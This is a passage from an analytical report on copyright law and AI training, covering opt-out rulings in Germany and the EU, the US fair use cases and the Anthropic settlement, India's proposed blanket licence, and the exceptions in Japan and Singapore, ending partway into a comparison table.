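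On 10 December 2025, the appeal court also ruled for LAION, holding that both exceptions covered the download. It took a stricter view of opt-outs, requiring that a machine be able to interpret a reservation, not merely find it. Mondaq's *Text and data mining for AI training* explains that Kneschke had not shown that any machine could do this in 2021. The court confined its reasoning to the steps before training. The case is now at the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

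Judges elsewhere have also disagreed. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* is the source for the Dutch and Danish decisions in the table, neither of which concerned AI training.

| Who | When | What an opt-out needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg, first instance | September 2024 | Ordinary language might be enough if software can understand it |
| Amsterdam | Late 2024 | No single format, but automated systems must be able to detect and process it |
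| Danish Maritime and Commercial Court | October 2025 | A ban in a public web page's data policy could be enough |
| Hamburg, on appeal | December 2025 | A machine must be able to interpret it, and ordinary language failed that test for 2021 |
| Adviser to the EU's Court of Justice | November 2026 | Terms of use could be enough if current crawlers reliably understand them |

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the Hamburg appeal court was judging the technology of 2021. Language models can now read terms of use easily, so the same sentence on a website could have been invalid as an opt-out when LAION crawled the site and be valid today. Accepting such sentences would help owners who never learned to write a robots.txt file. It would also make compliance more expensive, since a developer would have to interpret the terms of millions of sites, in every language, and record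 what they were on the day of the crawl.

### GEMA v OpenAI and the lyrics in the weights

Opt-outs do not address the problem of models memorising works. GEMA, the German collecting society for music, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in reply to simple prompts. On 11 November 2025, a month before the Hamburg appeal ruling, the Munich Regional Court ruled that the models had memorised the lyrics and that the memorised text was itself a reproduction.

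OpenAI argued that the mining exception covered its copying of song lyrics. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the court separated three phases: assembling the data, training the model, and using it afterwards. The exception can excuse copies a company makes to analyse a work. But a song that stays in the finished model no longer serves any analysis, so the court did not excuse that copy.

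This gives owners who never opted out a possible claim. A songwriter who has never heard of robots.txt may be unable to sue over the training, but able to sue if the model has stored her lyrics. Developers would have to prevent memorisation or buy licences for the works their models memorise most, which tend to be famous ones.

The German ruling does not contradict the English ruling in Getty's case a week earlier, which concerned a model that had stored no pictures. A court of first instance issued the German ruling, so higher German courts could disagree.

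### Like Company v Google at the Court of Justice

The first generative AI case to reach the EU's top court arose from a news story about dolphins. Like Company runs a free, ad-supported Hungarian news site about Lake Balaton. In July 2023 the site reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. Someone later asked Google's chatbot to summarise the story. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the answer included details that were not in the article: a pool 25 metres long and 5 metres deep, and critics who feared the dolphins would not adapt.

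Like Company sued under a special right that the 2019 directive gives press publishers over online use of their publications, rather than ordinary copyright. In April 2025 the Hungarian court sent the Court of Justice four questions, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. The Court of Justice heard the case on 10 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*.

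Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general at the Court of Justice of the European Union, published his advice on 3 November. An advocate general proposes a ruling, which the judges often follow but don't have to. The court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), says he advised the judges not to answer the questions about training. Nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and in his view training is not an "online use" of them.

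He still gave his opinion on training, which was that Article 4 generally allows developers to train on protected works if they have lawful access and nobody has opted out. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) adds that he accepted robots.txt as a way to opt out, and pointed owners who want to check compliance to the training summaries under the AI Act. Those summaries will rarely show the owner of a small site whether a developer complied.

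Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, also rejected two arguments from opposite sides of the dispute. Some scholars think training copies nothing that copyright protects. Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, argues that a model encodes statistical patterns rather than fixing an author's expression. But Szpunar concluded that training does involve reproductions, and that Article 4 makes them lawful. Creators' groups say an exception this wide fails the three-step test, but Szpunar found that it passes. Australia could cite that finding to defend its own opt-out, although it would not bind a trade panel. Szpunar also warned that some of his views on training were provisional.

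On chatbot answers he was more favourable to publishers. A chatbot that fetches an article can infringe the publisher's right in either of two ways:

- It gets at the article unlawfully, for example by bypassing a paywall.
- Its answer reuses the article's wording or manner of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

Publishers have no exclusive right to the facts. The chatbot's provider is responsible for such copying if it is inherent in the provider's business model, or if the provider has not taken credible steps to prevent it. He also rejected Google's argument that a publisher who puts an article online for free has implicitly agreed to this use.

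Like Company may not gain much from the opinion, although Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) treated it as a defeat for Google. Szpunar thought Like Company's one example did not appear to meet his test. The chatbot's mistakes probably helped Google, because an answer full of invented details is hard to describe as a copy of the article.

In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, the competition scholar Schrepel (2026) counted 34 assumptions about the market in the opinion and found no source for 18 of them. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain, which he says no competition authority has found. This is a serious criticism of any opt-out, because if a news site refuses training and offers Google a licence, Google can train on other sites' reports of the same events instead. If the site also blocks Google's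 main crawler, it risks losing the search traffic it needs to pay its journalists.

The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2026) had urged the judges to be cautious. If the judges take Szpunar's advice and do not rule on training, the authoritative answer will have to wait for another case. The court has not set a date for judgment.

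### The Parliament's demands and the Commission's review

The European Parliament wants to change the rules without waiting for the court. In March 2026 it adopted a non-binding resolution by Axel Voss, a German conservative. The resolution called for fair payment to creators, detailed lists of the works that developers use, and EU copyright rules for every generative model sold in the EU, wherever it was trained. The Parliament also rejected the idea of a worldwide licence granted for a flat payment, which is close to the fund AI companies reportedly offered in Australia a few months later.

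Only the Commission can propose the legislation. It was gathering evidence for a copyright impact assessment in June, when the consumer group Euroconsumers (2026) replied, and it held a further consultation in October. It has also been considering which opt-out methods developers should have to recognise. Writing for a technology industry blog, Wham (2026) warned in *Copyright & AI* that mandating ineffective methods would make AI development harder and more expensive, and asked the Commission to support international standards instead. Publishers, by contrast, worry that if the Commission recognises only the methods that large AI companies already like, opt-outs that owners made by other methods may not count.

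Privacy regulators may give robots.txt more force in the meantime. In October the European Data Protection Board was consulting on draft guidance that AI developers should avoid sites that block scraping, as Rijo (2026) reported in *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*. The guidance concerns personal data, so it would protect sites with many user profiles more than publishers of novels.

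## Fair use, lobbying and settlements in the United States

American copyright law has no opt-out for AI training. A developer that copies a book without permission relies on the fair use defence, and a judge decides afterwards whether it succeeds. AI companies have argued fair use in court since 2023, and in 2025 they also asked the White House to protect it.

### What the companies asked for in Washington

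In early 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on a national AI plan. OpenAI replied on 13 March that if Chinese developers could use any data they liked while American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". It wanted the government to defend fair use at home and to stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their legal regimes on American AI firms. Google wrote that fair use and exceptions for text and data mining let developers avoid long, unpredictable negotiations with data owners.

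More than 400 actors, directors and musicians, including Paul McCartney and the Australian actor Cate Blanchett, responded in an open letter that such valuable companies could negotiate licences as other industries do. OpenAI did not address this possibility in its warning. Losing fair use would make training data more expensive, perhaps much more so, but companies could still buy a lot of it.

The U.S. Copyright Office, which advises Congress, released its report on AI training on 9 May 2025. The Office thought that training would often be transformative, meaning that works were used for a new purpose, but that some training would go beyond fair use. Its clearest example was a company that copies "vast troves" of works, especially from illegal sources, to generate material that competes with them. The Office also rejected the comparison between AI training and a person learning by reading,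 and advised the government to let licensing markets develop without intervention.

The next day, the White House dismissed Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office. She sued, and in September 2025 an appeals court let her return to work while the case continued. The report does not bind judges, though they can adopt its reasoning.

President Trump took the companies' side that July, saying that an AI program could not succeed if its developers had to pay for every article or book it learned from. In recommendations to Congress in March 2026, the White House said it believed training did not violate copyright, but it acknowledged opposing arguments and wanted the courts to decide. It also suggested letting rights holders bargain collectively with AI companies without breaking competition law.

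On 1 September 2026 the administration filed a 20-page brief in the New York litigation against OpenAI, warning that a misunderstanding of fair use would hold back creative and scientific progress (United States, 2026). Its examples included an OpenAI model that disproved a conjecture in geometry and Anthropic's work on protein design. These are real public benefits, but they don't show that the models needed unlicensed news articles to achieve them. Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade body, described the national security argument as tech industry lobbying "masquerading as national security policy".

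Congress has not settled whether companies may train AI on copyrighted work without consent, so American policy on training still comes mainly from judges. In July 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would let people sue companies for training on their work without consent. Another bill, the TRAIN Act, would let rights holders subpoena a developer to find out whether it had copied their work. Neither had become law by early December 2026.

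### How three courts applied the four factors

The most important rulings came from three cases. Ross Intelligence, the defendant in the first, built a legal search engine. Anthropic and Meta, the defendants in the other two, trained general-purpose language models on books. The table shows which side each fair use factor favored. For Bartz v. Anthropic, it covers only the copies Anthropic used for training.

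| Factor | Thomson Reuters v Ross (appeal, 2026) | Bartz v Anthropic (2025) | Kadrey v Meta (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Against Ross, which had the same purpose as the owner | For Anthropic | For Meta |
| Nature of the work | Slightly for Ross, because the text was largely factual | Against Anthropic, because the books were expressive | Against Meta, for the same reason |
| Amount taken | Against Ross, which could have used free material | For Anthropic, which had reason to copy whole books | For Meta, for the same reason |
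| Effect on the market | Against Ross, which was building a substitute | For Anthropic | For Meta, because the authors lacked evidence of harm |

#### Thomson Reuters v Ross

Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters, adds headnotes to court opinions. Its editors write these short summaries of the points of law. Ross wanted to sell a rival service that answered questions in plain English with passages from court opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, each with a legal question and several passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor's staff based thousands of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, and the "great" passages were usually the ones Westlaw had linked to those headnotes.

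The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, revised his 2023 ruling in a *Memorandum Opinion* (Bibas, 2025). He decided, without a jury, that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that fair use did not excuse the infringement.

The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit agreed on 29 September 2026, in the first appeal ruling on fair use and AI training. Judge Montgomery-Reeves, who wrote the opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), called the case "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross argued that its users never saw the headnotes, because it used them only in training. The judges considered the purpose of the training and found that both companies used the headnotes to help people find law.

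The judges also rejected the argument that copying the headnotes was necessary. Ross had about ten million court opinions that nobody owned and could have written its own questions from those. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the opinion: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

Bibas had treated the amount Ross copied as a point in the company's favour, according to the law firm Klehr's *Delaware Federal Court Rejects an AI Company's Fair Use Defense*. The appeal judges counted it against Ross, even though the company had taken less than 0.1% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. That could matter to larger developers, which often point out that their users see little of the text in the training data. But those developers have a better argument than Ross did for needing the text they copy, since no stock of free text can replace all modern books and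 journalism.

The ruling is a weak guide to chatbot cases because Ross's system did not generate new text. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) adds that the headnotes were less creative than most works in the other lawsuits and that the two products competed more directly. Madigan (2026), of the Copyright Alliance, nonetheless argued in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the reasoning threatens other AI companies. The best support for this argument is that the court refused to treat training as a new purpose in itself.

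Some authors' representatives disliked the decision. In Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Dave Hansen argued that the court had misapplied merger, the doctrine that nobody can own the wording of an idea when there are very few ways to express it. There are nearly that few ways to summarize a legal rule in one sentence. Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that Ross has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the three judges "asked the wrong question" throughout.

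In April, the same court had looked more favorably on copying. According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, it held that a website probably made fair use of technical standards by republishing them word for word, because building codes had adopted them as law. The standards' owner had failed to prove that the site was taking its customers. Thomson Reuters had much better evidence of lost customers, since some law firms had switched from Westlaw to Ross.

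#### Bartz v Anthropic

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in San Francisco in 2024. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and thrown the paper away.

Judge William Alsup ruled on 23 June 2025 that training Claude on the authors' books was fair use. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) describes the ruling as a win for the AI industry. Alsup thought the purpose of the training was highly transformative, and the authors had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books. He also allowed Anthropic's scanning of printed books, because the company had bought each one and replaced it with a single digital copy.

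Alsup treated the pirated copies differently. Anthropic had kept them in a permanent general-purpose library, which included books it might never use for training. He held that the later training did not excuse this copying, and sent the question of damages to trial.

#### Kadrey v Meta

Two days later, in the same court, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against 13 authors, including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman. Meta had also used pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Chhabria treated the downloads as a step towards training, so he gave their source less weight than Alsup had. He left open a separate claim that Meta had shared pieces of the books with others while downloading them.

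Chhabria said his ruling did not mean that Meta's training was lawful. In his view, training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, and these authors had lost because they "made the wrong arguments" and offered too little evidence. Because the case was not a class action, other authors could still sue Meta with better evidence.

### Three ideas of harm to the market

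The judges disagreed most about the fourth factor. They all accepted that a copy which replaces the original harms its market. A chatbot that printed Ruth Calder's whole Antarctic crime novel on request could reduce her sales. In Kadrey, Llama could not reproduce more than 50 words of any of the books, so the authors could not rely on this kind of harm.

A second kind of harm is dilution. Even if a model never quotes Calder, she could lose sales if its users publish 5,000 cheap crime novels a year and her readers buy some of those instead. Alsup did not think copyright protected authors from this, and compared it to schoolchildren learning to write from books and later publishing competing ones. Chhabria thought the comparison was badly wrong, because one person with a model can produce far more books than any pupil. He regarded dilution as potentially the strongest argument against fair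 use. The Copyright Office had accepted the theory a month earlier, though it acknowledged that this was "uncharted territory".

Chhabria is right that scale matters, but market dilution is difficult to prove. Calder would have to show that readers had turned from books like hers to AI-generated ones. She might also have to show that training on protected novels caused the shift, since a model trained only on old or licensed fiction could flood the same market. Dilution should be easier to prove for routine news stories or stock music than for novels that readers choose because of who wrote them.

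The third kind of harm is the loss of a licence fee. Bibas counted the potential market for AI training data in Thomson Reuters' favour, which Klehr considered very useful to claimants against other AI companies. Alsup and Chhabria refused to count such fees because they considered the argument circular, since an author loses a fee only if the law already entitles her to charge one. But as more developers sign licences, it becomes harder to argue that the market does not exist. The WTO panel on music in American bars took a broader view than the two California judges and counted markets that were likely to become important.

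### The news and lyrics cases

The largest test is in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling lawsuits by news publishers and authors against OpenAI and Microsoft. The New York Times sued in December 2023. On 4 September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and five news organisations each asked him to decide central questions without a trial.

According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, OpenAI counted 24 word-for-word reproductions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or about one in 830,000. The publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft counted 10.8 million articles that the companies had copied. OpenAI's figure is good evidence that people rarely use ChatGPT to read whole articles. But it does not count summaries, which might satisfy a reader just as well, and it does not address the complaint about copying for training.

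According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), a victory for the Times could wreck AI companies' business models, while a defeat could weaken publishers' control over their work. The effect might be smaller if Stein separates training from outputs, because each side could then win on one issue. OpenAI has made a similar request in the authors' cases (OpenAI, 2026). Stein appears not to have ruled on fair use by early December.

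In December 2025 he held that a crawler that ignores robots.txt does not break the American law against bypassing technical protections, as Sookman explains in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*. An American publisher therefore cannot use that law to enforce a robots.txt entry, but in the European Union the same entry can remove the developer's defence under Article 4.

The music publishers' case against Anthropic, in California, resembles GEMA's successful claim in Munich. Universal, Concord and ABKCO say that Anthropic infringed copyright in the lyrics of 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and through Claude's answers, and that neither was fair use (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic replies that the training was fair use and that its users, not the company, cause Claude to produce any lyrics (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for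 summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

These publishers have an advantage the authors in Bartz lacked, because their complaint includes outputs. But Judge Eumi Lee has been hard to predict:

- In March 2025 she refused to order Anthropic to stop using the lyrics while the case continued. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) says she found the requested order too broad and saw no irreparable harm.
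- Later that year she let the publishers pursue Anthropic over lyrics that its users generate, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers' copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion*.
- In October 2026 she suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, as Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports.
- At a later hearing she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery", and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output in dispute. Her remarks appear in Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

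In November a California judge dismissed a larger claim, over more than 20,000 songs, against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that the publishers may file an amended complaint.

As of early December 2026, no American appeals court had decided whether training a generative model is fair use. The Ross ruling binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but courts in California and New York, where most of the major AI cases are, can take a different view. A developer that trains on lawfully bought books has a strong defence before a judge who agrees with Alsup, but a weaker one against a claimant with the kind of evidence Chhabria wanted.

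### The US$1.5 billion settlement

Anthropic agreed to settle the Bartz case a few weeks after Alsup let the authors sue on behalf of everyone whose books were in two of its pirated collections, LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror. The company had already won the part of the case about training, but it still faced a trial over the pirated copies, planned for December 2025.

The potential damages explain the size of the deal. Statutory damages for the 482,460 books on the settlement list would have been about US$362 million at the minimum rate and more than US$72 billion at the maximum rate for wilful infringement. The company agreed to pay US$1.5 billion, or about US$3,100 per book, a little over four times the minimum.

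To qualify, a book needed timely registration with the Copyright Office and either an ISBN or an Amazon identification number. These conditions help explain why fewer than half a million titles qualified out of more than seven million downloaded copies, many of which were duplicates.

If Calder's novel qualified, she would share the US$3,100 with her publisher. Trade authors and publishers split the money equally unless they have agreed otherwise. An equal split would leave her about US$1,550 before lawyers' fees and costs, which come out of the same fund. The lawyers at first planned to seek a quarter of the fund, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, and the court eventually granted their fee request only in part.

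Anthropic must also destroy the files it downloaded from the two libraries, as *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors' Class Action Lawsuit* explains, but it can keep models it has already trained. In return, the authors gave up claims over its past use of the listed books. They kept any claims over Claude's outputs, and the company gained no licence for future training.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026 in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She overruled all 53 objections. Pawlak (2026), in *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*, reports that claimants filed claims for 91.3% of the works, an unusually high rate for a class action. Owners withdrew 1,802 works, less than 0.5%, to keep the right to sue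 separately.

Anthropic is paying the settlement in four instalments, the last due in September 2027. Pawlak (2026), in *Bartz v Anthropic*, wrote in August that authors would receive roughly 70% of their money no earlier than the end of the year, and the rest later. An appeal could have delayed payment further, and objectors had until 19 August to file one.

The settlement shows that piracy can be very expensive, but Anthropic paid US$3,100 a book to avoid the risk of statutory damages, so the sum is not the market price of a licence to train on a book. Under Alsup's ruling, the company could have bought a second-hand copy of the same book for a few dollars, scanned it and trained on it without paying the author anything.

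### Two Australian claims about American law

AI companies and their supporters in Australia say that American law permits training that Australian law forbids. The best evidence for this is the treatment of second-hand books. If a company bought a used copy of Calder's novel in California and scanned it there, under Alsup's reasoning it could train a commercial model on the text. The same copying in Sydney would probably infringe her copyright, no matter how transformative its purpose.

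But the claim is too broad, because American law does not give developers a general permission to train. Treasury was right to tell Jim Chalmers in April 2026 that the law was unsettled. Ross lost, Anthropic paid heavily for pirated copies, and Chhabria almost invited the next group of authors to bring better evidence. The companies have a good chance of winning in the United States, and that has been enough for them to train there on an enormous scale while the lawsuits continue.

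Rights holders claim the opposite, that the two countries' laws have similar effects because AI companies end up paying in both. Bartz supports this only to a limited extent, since Anthropic paid because of how it obtained the books. Licensing deals between American publishers and AI companies are better evidence, though a developer may sign one to get access to an archive or avoid a lawsuit even if it doesn't need permission to train. Calder can refuse to let a company copy her novel for training in Australia, but if Alsup is right, she can't stop a company in California from training on a copy it has bought.

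US courts can award statutory damages for copyright infringement, but Australian courts cannot. A developer could therefore owe much more in the United States for using the same pirated file, even if Australia's rules are stricter. An Australian court could still order the company to stop infringing, which may worry a business with an expensive new data centre more than the damages would.

Two trial judges ruled for the developers but disagreed about why, and American judges will probably not resolve that difference before Australia legislates. The losing side is likely to appeal whatever Stein and Lee decide. The Times has already waited three years for a fair use ruling, which is a discouraging sign for the court intervention that Rod Sims has urged in Australia. If the Australian government introduces its bill in early 2027 to match American law, it will be relying on those two trial rulings.

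## India's compulsory licence proposal and the broad exceptions of Japan and Singapore

Governments can settle by statute whether AI companies may train on copyright works without permission, a question American judges are still deciding case by case. In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed requiring AI companies to pay for this training, while giving owners no right to refuse. Japan and Singapore let companies train without paying, and owners there have no general right to opt out. The main difference between these rules is whether owners would be paid, since they could rarely refuse under any of them.

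### One licence for the whole of India

India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), which is responsible for copyright, formed a committee on generative AI in April 2025. It published the committee's working paper, "One Nation, One License, One Payment", on 8 December. According to the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025), the committee rejected both the free exceptions that large technology companies favoured and the voluntary licensing that creators favoured.

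India's DPIIT committee proposed a statutory licence. Live Law's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works* explains that developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, "as a matter of right", and would owe royalties to the owners. Owners could not opt out. LexisNexis' *DPIIT committee on AI and copyright suggests compromise position on data mining* (2025) reports that a single non-profit body would collect the royalties for its members and for owners who had not joined. The committee called this body the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT).

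A government-appointed committee would set the royalty rates, and courts could review them, according to Storyboard18's *DPIIT extends consultation on generative AI–copyright framework till February 6* (2026). BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India* adds that royalties would depend on a developer's revenue and could apply retrospectively. LexisNexis reports that Himani Pande, a senior DPIIT official, said CRCAT would ask for payment only once a company had commercialised its model.

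If the rate were 1%, a chatbot company that earned US$500 million a year in India would owe US$5 million. If CRCAT kept a tenth for its costs and divided the rest equally among 300,000 rights holders, each would receive US$15. If the same rate applied to worldwide revenue of US$20 billion, the company would owe US$200 million and each rights holder would receive US$600. Which revenue counts could therefore matter far more than a small change in the rate. If royalties were also retrospective, another US$300 million of Indian revenue from earlier years would add US$3 million to what the company owed.

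The proposal has advantages for both AI companies and small copyright owners. A company would need only one licence, which would cover the "long tail" of owners that Anthropic worried about in Australia. A start-up in Pune with annual sales of US$200,000 would owe US$2,000 at the same hypothetical rate, and nothing until it began selling. It might spend more than that on legal fees to negotiate one licence with a large publisher. A freelance photographer could earn something without having to find a buyer or watch for crawlers, as long as CRCAT could locate her.

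The copyright holder would still have no say over the price or how her work is used. Australia has been considering a statutory licence with the same trade-off, but the Indian committee recommended one.

### Why both sides opposed the licence

Nasscom, India's main technology industry association, sat on the committee and dissented. In a February 2026 post quoted by the Digital Creators Coalition, it argued that India had not yet examined its licensing market and that legislation risked displacing deals that were "quietly working". It cited the U.S. Copyright Office's advice to let the licensing market develop. Nasscom was right that the government should find out what deals exist before replacing them. But private deals are likely to leave out most freelance photographers and small websites, which CRCAT was meant to pay.

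Rights holders objected to losing the power to refuse a licence. A publisher that wanted more than the official rate could not withhold its archive. In its *Comments on the DPIIT Working Paper on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright*, the Indian consumer policy group CUTS raised concerns about competition and market design and preferred arrangements based on consent.

Other critics doubted that companies should have to pay. Agrawal (2026), in *A Doctrinal Critique of the DPIIT Working Paper on Generative AI*, argued that the committee had designed a remedy without first showing that training was a legal wrong, and that its plan would harm the content owners it was supposed to help. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, supported the aims of paying creators and putting start-ups on an equal footing, but called the method heavy-handed. Its *Takshashila Policy Advisory*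 (2026) recommended an opt-out exception for publicly accessible material and commercial licences for private datasets.

According to the Digital Creators Coalition, the US government also opposed the plan. American companies would probably pay much of any Indian royalty, so they had an interest in stopping it. The objection also fits the position the United States later took in September 2026, when it urged G20 countries, including India, to allow AI training on creators' work (CNA, *US urges G20 countries to allow AI training on creators' work*, 2026).

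### The Delhi ruling and the stalled reform

On 24 July 2026 the Delhi High Court gave AI companies less reason to accept a compulsory royalty. The news agency ANI had sued OpenAI for training ChatGPT's models on its articles, and Justice Amit Bansal refused its request for an injunction while the case continued. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) calls this the first Indian decision to consider whether training a language model on copyright material infringes copyright.

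Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* reports that the judge provisionally found the training lawful under section 52(1)(a) of India's Copyright Act, the fair dealing provision. The judge thought developing a language model would be "economically unviable" if training required licences from many sources. He also considered the millions of Indians who use ChatGPT, many without paying.

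The judge's point about cost is a good argument against requiring a separate deal with every owner, but not against the committee's plan, under which a developer would deal only with CRCAT. His point about users does reveal a weakness in the plan, because if the royalty were based only on Indian revenue, people who used ChatGPT for free would add little to the fund, however much they relied on Indian journalism.

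The ruling is provisional and concerns only ANI's case. The Hindustan Times opinion article *No news content for AI-training without licences* (2026) warned developers not to mistake the ruling for permission to train on news without paying. Parliament could impose a royalty even if the final judgment favours OpenAI, but companies that can already train for free have little reason to support one.

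DPIIT took comments on the licence until 6 February 2026. It had planned to publish a second paper, on copyright in AI-generated works, about two months after the first and then amend the Copyright Act. By 4 October the committee had gone quiet and the second paper was not ready, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). On 2 November the Digital Creators Coalition told Australia's Prime Minister that India "has not moved forward" with the licence. The coalition credits the opposition for this, but the Delhi ruling may also have made reform seem less urgent.

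### Japan's test of enjoyment

Japan took the opposite approach in 2018, when its parliament added Article 30-4 to the Copyright Act. The article, in force since January 2019, lets people use a work without permission if their purpose is neither to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it nor to let others enjoy them. It lists data analysis, such as counting how often each word appears in a novel, as an example of a permitted use. The article covers commercial developers, requires no payment and gives copyright owners no general opt-out.

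Legislators reasoned that such uses do not normally compete with the sale of books or films to people who want to enjoy them. That reasoning is harder to defend for a model that writes stories. Its developer may not care about the plot of any novel in the training data, but may be building a product that people will read for enjoyment instead of the novels.

Under a proviso, the exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests, considering the nature and purpose of the work and how the developer uses it. The standard example is a company that copies a database instead of buying it, when the owner sells that database for computer analysis.

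In 2024 the Agency for Cultural Affairs, which oversees copyright in Japan, published guidance on how these rules apply to generative AI. The guidance does not bind courts, but it narrows the exception in several ways:

- A developer can have two purposes at once. If it trains a model on one illustrator's drawings so that the model will reproduce her creative expression, the article does not cover the copying. Imitating only her style is different.
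- A chatbot that looks up articles in order to reproduce their wording in its answers may also fall outside the article.
- Evading a block on AI crawlers, such as a robots.txt entry, may trigger the proviso if the site's owner appears likely to sell a database of the same material for analysis.
- Developers should not knowingly collect data from pirate sites. A developer that does so is more likely to be responsible if its model later produces infringing copies.

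A manga artist therefore has a weak claim if a company copies her work along with five million other pictures to train a general image generator. Her claim is much stronger if someone trains a model on 200 of her pages to produce more drawings of her characters.

In August 2025 the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun sued the American AI search company Perplexity in Tokyo, accusing it of copying about 120,000 articles. Nikkei and the Asahi Shimbun sued Perplexity later that month. The newspapers complain mainly about articles Perplexity retrieves to answer questions, so they could win without restricting the use of Article 30-4 for training. Artists have also relied on laws other than copyright. In September 2026 the voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda won a ruling that the law protects a human voice, in a case over videos that he said used an AI clone of his own (CNA's *Japan court rules human voice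 is protected in TikTok AI case* (2026)).

Japan's government has so far preferred disclosure to new limits on training. It released draft guidelines urging AI companies to explain how they collect training data (Japan Today, *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*), and had adopted them by 1 September 2026. *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (Amber V, 2026) reports that the Japanese public is sceptical because the guidelines are voluntary. An artist who cannot find out what a company copied will struggle to show that the proviso applies.

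### Singapore's exception and the price of access

Singapore's law mentions machine learning more directly. Section 244 of its Copyright Act 2021 lets people copy works for "computational data analysis", which includes using a work as an example to improve a computer program, such as using pictures to train software to recognise images. The Ministry of Law and the Intellectual Property Office of Singapore (IPOS) confirmed in *Public Consultation on Artificial Intelligence and Singapore's Intellectual Property Regime* (2026) that the exception covers commercial developers and generative AI.

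Developers must have lawful access to the work and may use their copies only for the analysis. A company cannot get around a paywall and then rely on section 244, but it may copy a page that anyone can open. It may also ignore robots.txt, which the government does not treat as legally binding.

Section 187 voids any contract term that directly or indirectly excludes or restricts the exception. The government reasoned that gaps in the data could make an analysis less useful or even biased.

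Suppose a Singapore news site charges readers S$20 a month. If its terms forbid AI training, the ban has no effect on a developer with a valid subscription. A developer that uses someone else's password, against the site's terms, may lack lawful access and lose the exception. The position is less clear if the terms allow only "personal use" without mentioning AI. The publisher could charge companies much more for a separate data feed, but a developer might try to copy the articles through the S$20 subscription instead.

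The Act gives breaking a database's terms of use as an example of unlawful access. But the Singapore Academy of Law's *Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception* (2026) found that a court might hold that a breach of contract is a private wrong and not "unlawful". The academy, a body for the legal profession, recommended amending the Act to say that access in breach of a valid contract is not lawful.

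The blogger Hugh Stephens, a critic of Singapore's law, objects in *Singapore's New Copyright Act Three Years On* that a developer may escape liability for using an infringing copy if it did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that the copy was infringing. The table compares how the three countries' rules would treat some common kinds of copying.

| What the developer copies | India's proposal | Japan | Singapore |
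|---|---|---|---|
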